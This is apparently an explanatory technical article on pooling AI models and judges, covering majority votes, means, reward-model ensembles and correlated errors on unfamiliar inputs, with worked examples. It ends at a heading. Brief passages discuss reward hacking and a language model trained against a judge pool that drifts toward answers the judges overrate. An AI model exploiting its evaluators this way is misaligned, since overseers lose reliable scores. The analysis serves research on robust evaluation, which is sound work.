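# How pooled AI models and raters behave on out-of-distribution inputs

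## How outputs are pooled and what each pooling rule assumes

Pooling means combining several judgments of the same item into one. A hospital may ask three radiologists to read a scan and go with the majority. A company may average the predictions of five neural networks, or have several language models grade a chatbot's answer and take the middle grade. Each radiologist, network or grader is a member of the pool, and the pooling rule is the procedure that combines their outputs. A pool of models is usually called an ensemble.

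Pooling helps when members make different mistakes. Suppose five members each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority is then right about 84% of the time. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the members are and how independent their mistakes are, and both can vary across inputs. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the inputs the members learned from, or unlike those used to design and tune the pooling rule.

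### Four common kinds of pool

A deep ensemble trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting values and averages their predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five networks and gave each one the full training set. Their results were worse when they followed an older practice and trained each network on its own random resample, which holds only about 63% of the distinct examples. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still ranked deep ensembles as the practical state of the art for estimating uncertainty.

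A pool can consist of repeated samples from one language model. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common final answer is chosen. Researchers call this self-consistency. More samples make the result steadier, but it settles on the model's most probable answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) both point out that when this answer is wrong, extra samples only make the vote more reliably wrong.

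A judge panel is a group of language models that grade the same answer, and a rule for combining their grades. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) built a panel from three small models, each from a different company. They combined correct-or-incorrect verdicts by vote but averaged grades from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority on the finer scale.

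A reward model is a network that learns from human choices between pairs of answers how to score new ones. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a language model to give answers that score well. That training itself shifts the language model's answers away from the ones people compared, so some developers train several reward models and pool their scores.

### Seven rules on one example

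Suppose five judges, A to E, grade answers from 0 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark, and a careful human supplies the true grade. The table shows the result of seven pooling rules in four cases. The fixed-weight rule counts A's grade twice. The learned-weight rule gives A 60% of the total weight and the others 10% each, because A did best on earlier answers.

| Rule | What it assumes | Familiar answer | Same answer, E refuses and the software records 0 | Unfamiliar answer, scattered errors | Unfamiliar answer, shared error |
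|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scores, A to E* | | 7, 8, 7, 6, 7 | 7, 8, 7, 6, 0 | 4, 10, 7, 9, 5 | 8, 8, 7, 9, 8 |
| *True grade* | | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Majority vote | Members are right more often than not and err on different items | pass, 5–0 | pass, 4–1 | pass, 3–2 | pass, 5–0 |
| Mean | Common scale; errors cancel; no extreme faults | 7.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Median | Common scale; only a minority of members are faulty | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
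| Minimum | Common scale; overrating is the danger, and at least one member avoids it | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Mean minus half the variance | Common scale; members disagree where they are wrong | 6.8 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Fixed weights | The designer's ranking of the members is right for this input | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Learned weights | Past accuracy carries over to this input | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 8.0 |

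In a two-way choice, a majority vote needs members that are right more than half the time. With more options, members can be right less often, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are scattered, so the vote still returns the right answer. If 40% of the answers were the same wrong value, the vote would return that value.

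A panel of more accurate models can do worse than a panel of less accurate ones when its members share errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show this on a true-or-false medical question. Four models from four companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, chose the right answer by three votes to one. A panel made up largely of GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, chose the wrong answer because nearly all of its members made the same error. A plain vote cannot correct for this because, as Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Majority Voting*, it gives every answer equal weight regardless of the members' skill and the overlap between them.

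The mean keeps information that a vote discards, since an 8 counts for more than a 6. But every score moves it, so replacing one 7 with a zero lowers the mean of five scores by 7/5, or 1.4 points, which here turns a pass into a fail. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proves that when scores have no upper or lower limit, a single faulty judge can bias the mean by any amount, however large the panel. The mean remains the best choice when the judges' errors are moderate and centred on the truth. A median stays within the range of the sound scores as long as fewer than half of the members are faulty. The share of faulty members at which a rule fails is called its breakdown point.

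The minimum and the penalty for spread come from work on reward models, where the main worry is that a bad answer will get a high score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, while the penalty lowers the score of answers on which members disagree. If one judge in the last column had still given a 3, the minimum would have been 3. But both rules treat a refusal as a very low grade.

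*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. The pooled score is −β log(average of e^(−r/β)), where r runs over the members' scores and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. The penalty rule, which subtracts 1/(2β) times the variance from the mean, is an approximation that is exact only if the scores follow a bell curve. The scores in the column with the refusal are far from a bell curve. At β = 1 the formula gives 1.6 and the approximation 1.5, but at β = 0.5 the formula gives 0.8 and the approximation −2.6, which is below every judge's score and off the scale. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming something about how the members' scores spread around the truth.

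All the rules that work on scores also need a common scale, which reward models lack by default. As *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) explains, training fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt would leave the fit to the human choices unchanged. If each reward model has its own arbitrary offset, the minimum is just the score from the model with the lowest offset, and the median is meaningless too. A mean still ranks the answers to one prompt correctly, because the offsets raise them all equally. Eisenstein and colleagues solved the problem by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

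Weights can come from a designer's judgment, from accuracy on labelled items, or from the pattern of agreement among members, which requires no labels. A standard choice for a question with two possible answers is to give a member with accuracy p the weight log(p/(1 − p)). A member with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so one member at 90% outvotes five at 60%. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) note in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that this weighting is optimal if the members err independently. The accuracies must also still hold for the inputs at hand.

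Weights learned from one kind of question can favour the wrong model on another. In the pool of nine small language models that Rozza and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-3B answered 76.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 57.5% of the arithmetic problems correctly, while OLMo-2-1B answered 38.3% and 74.2%. One remedy is to set new weights for every item. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a panel in which a separate model predicts how reliable each judge will be on the text in question. This assumes that the predictor also works on unfamiliar texts. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, combined six signals to weight repeated samples and found no gain outside the domain on which the combination was learned.

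### Two ways to fall outside the design

"Out-of-distribution" covers two problems. The item may be unfamiliar to the pool's members, which makes each member more likely to be wrong. The members' outputs may also violate an assumption of the pooling rule, whether or not the item is unfamiliar.

The refusal in the table is an example of broken output on an ordinary item. Four judges grade the answer much as before, but the fifth returns no grade and the software records a zero. Acharya and colleagues measured how often 13 judges returned output that the software could not read. The average was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and the smallest judge reached 33% on multilingual prompts. The treatment of unreadable output follows a convention that few users see. Rozza and colleagues drop a missing answer, which in the table would bring the mean back to 7. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges,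 Two Effective Votes*, replaced unreadable verdicts, fewer than one in a thousand, with an arbitrary label.

The column with scattered errors is the reverse case. The answer is unfamiliar to all five judges and only one grades it correctly, but the mean and the median both equal the correct grade of 7 because the errors fall on both sides of it. The weighted rules do worse because they give more weight to judge A, whose grade is 3 points too low. The mean with a penalty drops to 4.4, which is too low for this answer, although the spread is a fair sign that the judges can't grade it reliably.

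No rule in the table corrects an error that all the judges share. All five judges overrate the answer, perhaps because it is long and fluent, and they agree so closely that the penalty is close to zero. This can happen even on ordinary-looking items. Kohli gave nine leading models 1,000 items from a public dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, a task older than any of the models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Human annotators also disagree on some of those items, so "wrong" there means differing from the majority of 100 people.

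### Beating the average member and beating the best one

A claim that pooling improves accuracy needs a comparison, and there are two common ones. The easier is with the average member, which is what a user would get by picking a member at random. For some measures the pool cannot lose. The squared error of a mean is never larger than the average squared error of its members, on any input whatever. For the answer with the refusal, the mean's squared error is about 2, the judges' average is about 10, and the two judges who said 7 have an error of zero. So a mean that beats its average member by squared error has passed no test of robustness at all. (A vote has no such guarantee, as the members with 40% accuracy showed.)

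It is harder for a pool to beat its best member than its average member. In the pool of Rozza and colleagues, a majority vote answered 63.0% of 1,560 questions correctly, compared with 48.1% for the average model and 75.0% for the best. The pool reached 76.9% when they combined each model's full spread of answers using weights estimated from agreement alone. Part of that improvement came from sampling the models eight times on arithmetic. With the same sampling, the best model reached 75.3%, so the pool led by 1.6 points. Most of that lead came from arithmetic, where the best model is weak.

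Judge panels also don't always beat their best member. Verga and colleagues reported that their panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did on three question-answering datasets, but GPT-4 was not a member. The panel beat all its own members on two of the datasets and lost narrowly to one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, on the third. Kohli's panel of nine scored 77.7% on one dataset, where its best judge scored 84.2%. Pooling repeated runs of one model can also score lower than a single run. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for a separate single call and 80.2 for the best of the three runs. The vote scored lower because the runs shared the same misreadings.

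Comparing a pool with its best member is unfair to the pool if that member is identified after seeing the results. Choosing the member beforehand requires labelled items, and a choice made on familiar items may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. A fair test requires picking the member on one set of inputs and scoring it on another, as Rozza and colleagues did. Under a real shift, a pool could score worse than the member that turns out to be best and still be the wiser choice for someone who cannot identify that member in advance.

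### Confidence and calibration

Many pools report a confidence along with the answer. A pool is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. The weighted pool of Rozza and colleagues had an average confidence of 99.1% but was right 76.9% of the time, likely because its formula treats each agreeing model as independent evidence, although the models agree on wrong answers more often than independent models would. On unfamiliar inputs, calibration often matters more than accuracy, because a user who knows the pool is unsure can ask someone else.

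### Kinds of evidence

Theorems can show how a pooling rule will behave if its assumptions hold, and how much it loses if they fail in a stated way, but not whether they hold for a given set of models. Researchers have long studied how to weight unreliable human annotators, though language models may not make the same kinds of errors as people. In experiments on image classifiers, researchers can isolate a cause by blurring or distorting a picture by a known amount while keeping the correct label, but most real shifts are less tidy. In experiments with reward models, the training itself causes the shift, and the judge of true quality is often a larger model that may share the pool's mistakes.

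Audits measure how often existing models fail together on real questions, but their results apply only to the models and questions tested. Stress tests, in which researchers plant faulty raters or hostile inputs, show what a pooling rule can withstand but not how common such faults are. Records of forecast pools in use come closest to showing how pooling works in practice, since nobody designed the shifts in them. However, they seldom allow a clean comparison, because several things tend to change at once.

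## Theory: what can be proved about pools whose members fail together

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest theorem about pooling dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet studied juries that decide by majority vote. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that members vote independently, each with the same probability p of choosing the right answer. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong, so the best jury has a single member.

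With nine members, the majority is right when five or more are right. If each member is independently right with probability p, the chance of exactly j right votes is C(9, j) p^j (1 − p)^(9 − j), where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of nine. At p = 0.7, the terms for five to nine right votes are 0.172, 0.267, 0.267, 0.156 and 0.040, which add up to about 90%. At p = 0.4, the sum is only 27%. So if unfamiliar inputs lower each member's accuracy from 70% to 40%, the vote's accuracy falls by 63 points, about twice the loss of a single member.

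*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a simple upper limit on the error of a majority vote. If n independent members are each correct with probability p, and p is above one half, the error is at most e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²). For nine members at 70%, the limit is 49%, far above the true error of 10%, but for 100 members it is 0.03%. The error falls this fast only if the votes are independent, and building the members separately does not make their votes independent.

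### Why separately built members fail together

In the 1980s, software engineers tried to protect critical systems by having several teams write the same program from one specification, running all the versions and taking the majority output. The teams worked separately so that their mistakes would be unrelated. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that even then, the versions' failures are correlated whenever some inputs are harder than others.

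Let w be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability w². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the square of the average of w plus the variance of w. If their failures were independent, it would be only the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

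Knight and Leveson published the best-known experimental test of independence in 1986. They had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran them on a million test inputs. The programs failed together far too often for their failures to be independent, but this result alone does not show that the cause was some inputs being harder than others.

The same algebra applies to AI models. If one item in five is unfamiliar, and each member is right on 70% of familiar items and 40% of unfamiliar ones, then each member is wrong on 36% of items overall. Two members with independent errors would both be wrong on 13.0% of items, but two of these members are both wrong on 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 14.4%. The correlation between two members' errors is the variance of difficulty divided by w̄(1 − w̄), where w̄ is the average error rate. In this example it is 0.0144/0.2304, or 0.0625. Even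 a correlation this small changes what happens as the pool grows.

| Members | Vote accuracy if each is right on 64% of items, independently | Vote accuracy with four familiar items to one unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 73.3% |
| 9 | 81.1% | 77.4% |
| 25 | 92.5% | 81.7% |
| 101 | 99.8% | 80.4% |

The right-hand column rises and then falls. On unfamiliar items, a vote of 25 members is still right about 15% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2%. With enough members, the vote is right on every familiar item and wrong on every unfamiliar one, so its accuracy settles at 80%.

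Fortuna and Bertalanič state this limit for repeated samples from one language model, which are independent once the question is fixed. The accuracy of a large vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. They also show that, for questions with two options, voting can change accuracy from that of a single sample by at most 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ), where p̄ is the average accuracy and ρ the error correlation. The bound follows because, on a question that the model gets right with probability p, unlimited voting changes the chance of success by the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never more than 2p(1 − p). Averaging 2p(1 − p) over all questions gives the bound. With an average accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.8, no number of samples can change accuracy by more than 8.4 percentage points.

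The test of this account used 13 open-weight models, with up to 30 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems. Voting gained almost none of that difference. The theory predicted the vote's accuracy to within 0.5 points on average. The models had to give the answer before explaining it, which lowers accuracy, so the figures describe quick answers better than careful reasoning.

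### The effective number of votes

Correlation also limits how much averaging can steady a result. Give each of k members a vote of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let every vote have variance σ² and every pair of votes correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

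An average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s for respondents who resemble their neighbours. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.25, nine members are equivalent to three independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 3.9, and the limit is four. At 0.5 the limit is two. Kohli's figure of about two effective votes from nine judges corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. If the correlations differ between pairs, their average replaces ρ, provided the members have equal variance.

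The first few members added to a pool account for most of the reduction in variance. Going from k to k + 1 members lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/(k(k + 1)). At a correlation ρ of 0.25, the second member lowers it by 0.375σ² and the tenth by 0.008σ².

The effective number measures a pool's steadiness, not its accuracy. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes this precise with a model in which each member has a hidden score and is right when that score is above zero. The score is the sum of a part shared by all members and a part specific to that member, both following bell curves. Lower variance makes the pool more accurate if its members are right more than half the time, and less accurate if they are right less than half the time.

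In this model, a vote also has a limiting error rate, which Turkmen and colleagues derived. If the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.25 and each member has 30% error, the vote's error never falls below about 15%, however many members join. If a shift raises each member's error to 60% and the correlation stays the same, the limit rises to 69%.

### The co-failure ceiling

Some limits on pooling hold without any assumption about how members' errors are correlated. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of items on which every member is wrong. Chen shows that if a pooling rule always picks one of the members' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β.

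A rule that always outputs some member's answer must be wrong on every item that all the members get wrong. These items make up a share β of the total, so the rule is right on at most a share 1 − β of all items.

The ceiling applies to plain and weighted votes. It also applies to routers, which send each question to one model, and to cascades, which run a cheap model first and a stronger one when the cheap model's confidence seems low. Training a better router cannot raise the ceiling. Perfect selection, which picks a correct member whenever there is one, would reach it exactly, so the largest possible gain over the best single member is that member's error rate minus β. If the best model is right 85% of the time and all models fail together on 5% of items, perfect selection adds 10 points. The idea is older than language models, and Chen credits it to the literature on combining classifiers.

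An average of numbers can exceed the ceiling because it can produce a value that no member gave. If two judges grade an answer 6 and 8 and the true grade is 7, both are wrong but their mean is right. A model that reads several answers and writes a new one can also exceed the ceiling. The median of an odd number of scores is always one member's score, so the ceiling applies to it.

A vote can fall far short of a high ceiling. In the pool with four familiar items to one unfamiliar, all nine members are wrong on only 0.2% of items, so the ceiling is 99.8%, but the vote is right only 77.4% of the time. The vote is wrong whenever the members with the right answer are outvoted.

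Chen turns the ceiling into a check that a buyer can run before building a router. The buyer tests every model on the same labelled questions and counts the ones they all fail. If all fail on 5 of 100 questions, a standard confidence interval for proportions gives 95% confidence that β is at least about 2%, so no selection rule can exceed about 98% accuracy. If the best model scores 94%, no rule can gain more than about four points over it, which may be too little to cover the cost. The check assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. The ceiling holds on any inputs, but the buyer has to measure β again after a shift.

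### What pairwise correlation leaves open

When a pool has three or more members, the co-failure rate cannot be worked out from the correlations between pairs of members. This is inconvenient because labelled data are scarce and researchers commonly report those correlations. Chen gives a small example, to which the table adds the case of full independence and the accuracy of a majority vote. In every row, each of three members is wrong on half of the items and any two are both wrong on a quarter of the items, so every pairwise correlation is zero.

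| | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong (β) | Majority is right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors always come in twos | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| Errors are fully independent | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 50% | 87.5% |
| Errors come alone or all together | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

No test based only on pairs of members can distinguish these rows. The share of items on which all members fail can be zero, an eighth or a quarter, and the accuracy of the vote ranges from 25% to 75%.

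The row with the most co-failure also has the best vote. Many of its members' errors fall on items that all of them get wrong, where two errors would have been enough to lose the vote, and on the other items they never form a wrong majority. A given number of errors makes the vote wrong on the most items when the errors always come in pairs. A low co-failure rate therefore helps a router, which needs only one right member, much more reliably than it helps a vote.

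In large pools, pairwise figures can be a very poor guide to how often all members fail together. Consider a hypothetical pool of nine in which every member fails on 5% of items, and each member errs independently on 20% of the rest. Each member is then wrong on 24% of items, the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.17, and all nine fail together on 5% of items. In a second pool of nine, the error rate and pairwise correlation are the same, but difficulty varies smoothly from item to item, following a beta distribution. All nine members of this pool fail together on only 0.24% of items. As more members are added, that rate falls towards zero, while the first pool's rate stays at 5%.

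Chen proves the same divergence for a bell-curve model fitted to the pairwise figures, and also found that real language models fail together more often than the bell-curve model predicts. The proof shows that correlations can be moderate even when a block of items is hard for every member of the pool. Finding out whether a given set of unfamiliar inputs contains such a block requires measurement.

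### When a majority vote provably helps

Accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine how well a vote performs, so a guarantee needs a further condition. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) starts from the worst case. Without any condition, a vote's error rate can be as much as twice the average member's. For example, suppose 50 of 101 members are perfect and the other 51 all fail on the same fifth of the items. The average error rate is about 10%, but the 51 outvote the 50 on every one of those items, so the vote is wrong 20% of the time.

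They rule this out with a condition they call competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on an item. A pool is competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2, items with W from t to just under 1/2 are at least as common as items with W from 1/2 to 1 − t. With t = 0.4, for instance, items that a narrow majority gets right (40% to just under 50% of members wrong) must be at least as common as items on which 50% to 60% are wrong.

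A competent pool's vote is never less accurate than its average member. The proof pairs each item the vote gets wrong with one it gets right. If 60% of members are wrong on an item, for example, competence guarantees it a partner on which at least 40% are wrong. The average member therefore makes at least 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 error across the two items, while the vote makes exactly one, and the same holds for every other pair. The vote is right on every unpaired item, so these items can only add to the average member's errors. The three-member pool whose members always err two at a time is not competent, and its vote is wrong on 75% of items although each member is wrong on only 50%.

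How much the vote improves accuracy depends on disagreement relative to error. Theisen and colleagues divide the disagreement rate, which is how often two randomly chosen members give different answers, by the average error rate. For a competent pool and two possible answers, the vote removes at least this ratio minus 1, and at most the ratio itself, as a share of the average member's errors. If members are wrong 20% of the time and disagree 12% of the time, the ratio is 0.6, so the vote removes at most 60% of the errors and its error rate is at least 8%. If they disagree 28% of the time, the ratio is 1.4, so the vote removes at least 40% of the errors and its error rate is at most 12%. With ten possible answers, the lower limit is 1.8 times the ratio minus 2.6, which is above zero only when the ratio exceeds 1.44.

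If errors rise faster than disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, the ratio of disagreement to error falls, and so does the maximum gain from voting. More disagreement therefore does not prove that pooling has become more useful. Theisen and colleagues found low ratios, often below 1, in networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly, as many modern image classifiers are. Random forests, which are pools of decision trees, gained more from pooling.

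They also checked whether real pools are competent. Pools of five image classifiers met the condition on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and on two kinds of shifted data, newly collected photographs of the same categories and several sets of artificially corrupted ones. Among pools of 25 language classifiers, the condition held on five tasks and failed slightly on two, where small test sets may have added noise. These results are encouraging for mild shifts in images, but the theorem compares the vote only with the average member, and a competent pool can still be less accurate than its best member.

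In a follow-up by largely the same team, *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) define a pool's polarization, which pairwise statistics do not capture. It is the share of items on which more than half of the members are wrong, divided by the average of W², the probability that two members drawn at random with replacement are both wrong on an item. The average of W² is 1/3 in every row of the three-member table, but the polarization is 2.25 when errors come in twos, 1.5 when they are independent, and 0.75 when they come alone or all together. Kim and colleagues prove that a competent pool has a polarization of at most 2.

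They conjecture that networks which fit their training data perfectly stay below 4/3. If so, and two random members of such a pool are both wrong on 9% of items, a majority of the pool is wrong on at most 12%. In their experiments, all but one of these pools stayed below 4/3, and pools tested on the newly collected photographs followed the same pattern. The pattern was found in independently trained image networks and may not hold for panels of language models, which can share training data and differ far more in skill.

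### Shared and individual error in averaged scores

Judges and reward models give scores, and the pool usually averages them. The mathematics is simpler than for votes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) writes each judge's score for an answer as the sum of three parts: the answer's true quality q, an offset that the judge applies to every answer to the same prompt, and an error e that varies from answer to answer. In a simple version, the error of judge j is e_j = c + u_j, where c is common to all judges and u_j is specific to judge j. The u_j are independent of each other and of c.

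Averaging J judges leaves c untouched and shrinks the rest. The variance of the pool's error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

The spread of the scores around their mean, in contrast, depends only on the judges' own errors. If the judges have the same offset, its expected value is

(J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Suppose four judges each have an error variance of 1. If they share none of that variance, the pool's error variance is 0.25 and the expected spread is 0.75. If they share half of it, the figures are 0.625 and 0.375, and if they share 90%, they are 0.925 and 0.075. Among pools of equally accurate judges, the one that disagrees most therefore has the most accurate average. Judges also disagree when their scores have different constant offsets, but this doesn't affect how the mean ranks the answers to a prompt.

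An identity in the published version of Theisen and colleagues explains the pattern. The average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their outputs. In the earlier example of a refusal recorded as a zero, the judges' average squared error is about 10, with about 2 from the error of their mean and about 8 from the variance. Disagreement, measured by this variance, is exactly the amount of squared error that averaging removes, but it gives no information about how much remains.

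Afrin and Shihab prove that the remaining common error cannot be determined from the scores alone. Each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and the judge's error. Let h be any pattern of adjustments to answers that averages zero over the candidate answers. If h is added to the true quality of every answer and subtracted from every judge's error, no score changes. Any statistic computed from the scores, including their spread and correlation, also stays the same, even though the judges' common error has changed. When five judges give 8, 8, 7, 9 and 8, we can't tell from those numbers whether the answer deserves an 8 or a 3. The same is true of a unanimous vote.

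Solving this problem requires either an assumption about how errors are structured or an outside anchor, meaning a measure of the right answer that does not come from the pool. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the anchor cannot be distinguished from an error common to all judges, because the same anchor value is subtracted from every score. In a simulation where the true variance of the pool's error was 0.625, an anchor with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two anchors removes this noise if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The variance is then estimated by the covariance between the pool's apparent error against one anchor and its apparent error against the other, which gave 0.623 in the simulation.

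Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. An exact check, such as comparing a numerical answer with the known solution, is a much better anchor, but few tasks allow one.

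### How far the best of K candidates is overrated

Pools of judges are often used to select an answer. A language model writes K candidates, the pool scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest average score. This favours answers the pool overrates. Even if the pool's errors average zero over all candidates, they average more than zero over the selected answers.

Afrin and Shihab bound the effect. Let z be the pool's error on a candidate, and assume that large errors are no more likely than under a bell curve with variance v. Formally, the average of e^(λz) is at most e^(λ²v/2) for every λ. The expected value of the largest of K such errors is then at most (log K)/λ + λv/2 for any positive λ, with natural logarithms. The best choice of λ is √(2 log K/v), which gives

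expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

plus the judges' average offset for the prompt, if there is one. The errors on different candidates need not be independent.

The loss in true quality has a similar limit. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, so its true quality can be lower by at most its own error minus the best candidate's error. The offset cancels in this difference, which is on average at most 2√(2v log K).

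The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates because of the logarithm. Going from 2 candidates to 32 multiplies it by √5, or about 2.24. Adding judges lowers the bound only by reducing v, which cannot fall below the variance of the common error.

Afrin and Shihab compared the bound with the errors of actual reward models on 120 prompts. They used a separate, stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. The observed figures are averages of the pool's largest error among the K candidates, which is at least as large as its error on the winner. Scores are in standardised units.

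| Pool | Bound, K = 2 | Observed, K = 2 | Bound, K = 32 | Observed, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.99 | 0.23 | 2.22 | 1.16 |
| Two judges | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2.20 | 1.02 |

The bound held throughout but was loose, especially for searches with few candidates. From 2 to 32 candidates, it grew 2.24 times while the observed error grew five to six times, so it limits overstatement but does not predict how fast it grows. Adding the second judge hardly lowered the bound because its errors were largely the same as the first judge's.

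The paper also reports a simulation with normally distributed errors, covering 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, with 50,000 prompts for each. No average exceeded its bound. The winner's overstatement reached at most 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality reached at most 12% of its bound. The simulation satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, so it checks the mathematics and the code but not whether real judges behave this way.

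A further test used GSM8K, where answers can be checked exactly. Five judges selected among 32 answers from a very small language model. Selecting by the mean of their scores gave a right answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had a right answer among the candidates. Compared with single judges, the five-judge pool improved the quality of the selected answers by 2.8 percentage points and reduced overstatement. Using the minimum score, penalizing disagreement or weighting judges by covariance did not detectably improve on the plain mean. The generator solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the result may not extend to stronger models.

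Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit for real judges without assuming bell-curve tails. Their certificate needs only a known range of scores and suitable anchors. On GSM8K, with 80 pairs of answers, it was valid but useless, because the allowance for sampling error (about 0.61) was much larger than the estimated variance (about 0.017). They calculate that a useful certificate would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

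### Which premises a distribution shift attacks

A shift can undo the benefit of a vote without changing the usual summary figures much. The next table uses the same nine members as before, which are right on 70% of familiar items and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and raises only the share of unfamiliar items.

| Share of unfamiliar items | Average member is right | Vote is right | Error correlation | Effective number of votes |
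|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 90.1% | 0 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 64% | 77.4% | 0.06 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 58% | 64.7% | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 52% | 52.0% | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 46% | 39.3% | 0.06 | 6.1 |
| 100% | 40% | 26.7% | 0 | 9.0 |

The vote beats the average member by 13 points when 20% of items are unfamiliar and trails by 7 when 80% are, although the effective number of votes is almost the same in both cases. At 60%, members are still right more than half the time on average, but the vote no longer has an advantage. The competence condition fails a little earlier, once more than about 54% of items are unfamiliar. When every item is unfamiliar, errors are independent and the vote performs worst. An audit that reports only correlation would rate that pool as highly as one facing only familiar items.

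The jury theorem does not apply to a type of item that members get right less than half the time, even if their average accuracy across all items is above one half. The effective number of votes depends on ρ, which changes with the mix of easy and hard items. The weights that minimise the pool's error variance depend on every correlation between members, so they are even more vulnerable to a change of inputs. The co-failure ceiling and the limit on what scores can reveal both restrict what a pool can do, and they hold wherever the inputs come from. The results that show a benefit from pooling all assume something about the inputs at hand, and checking that assumption requires labels or another outside anchor.

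The bound for selection among candidates requires the variance v to describe the answers that the search actually produces, but a search that reacts to earlier scores can move towards answers on which the judges err more. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to such a search if, at every step and given everything seen so far, the pool's errors still average zero and keep to the same limit on large errors. They note that this condition can fail when a language model trains against the pool, because the training changes which answers the judges have to score.

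## Studies of human annotators and of rules that weigh them

People usually label items because nobody knows the right answers yet, so there are seldom known answers to check a pool of human raters against. Medicine had this problem long before machine learning, since several doctors may record different findings for a patient whose true condition nobody knows. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rate from the findings alone. Researchers still use their method widely to pool crowd labels, and several groups have recently applied it to language models.

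### The Dawid-Skene model

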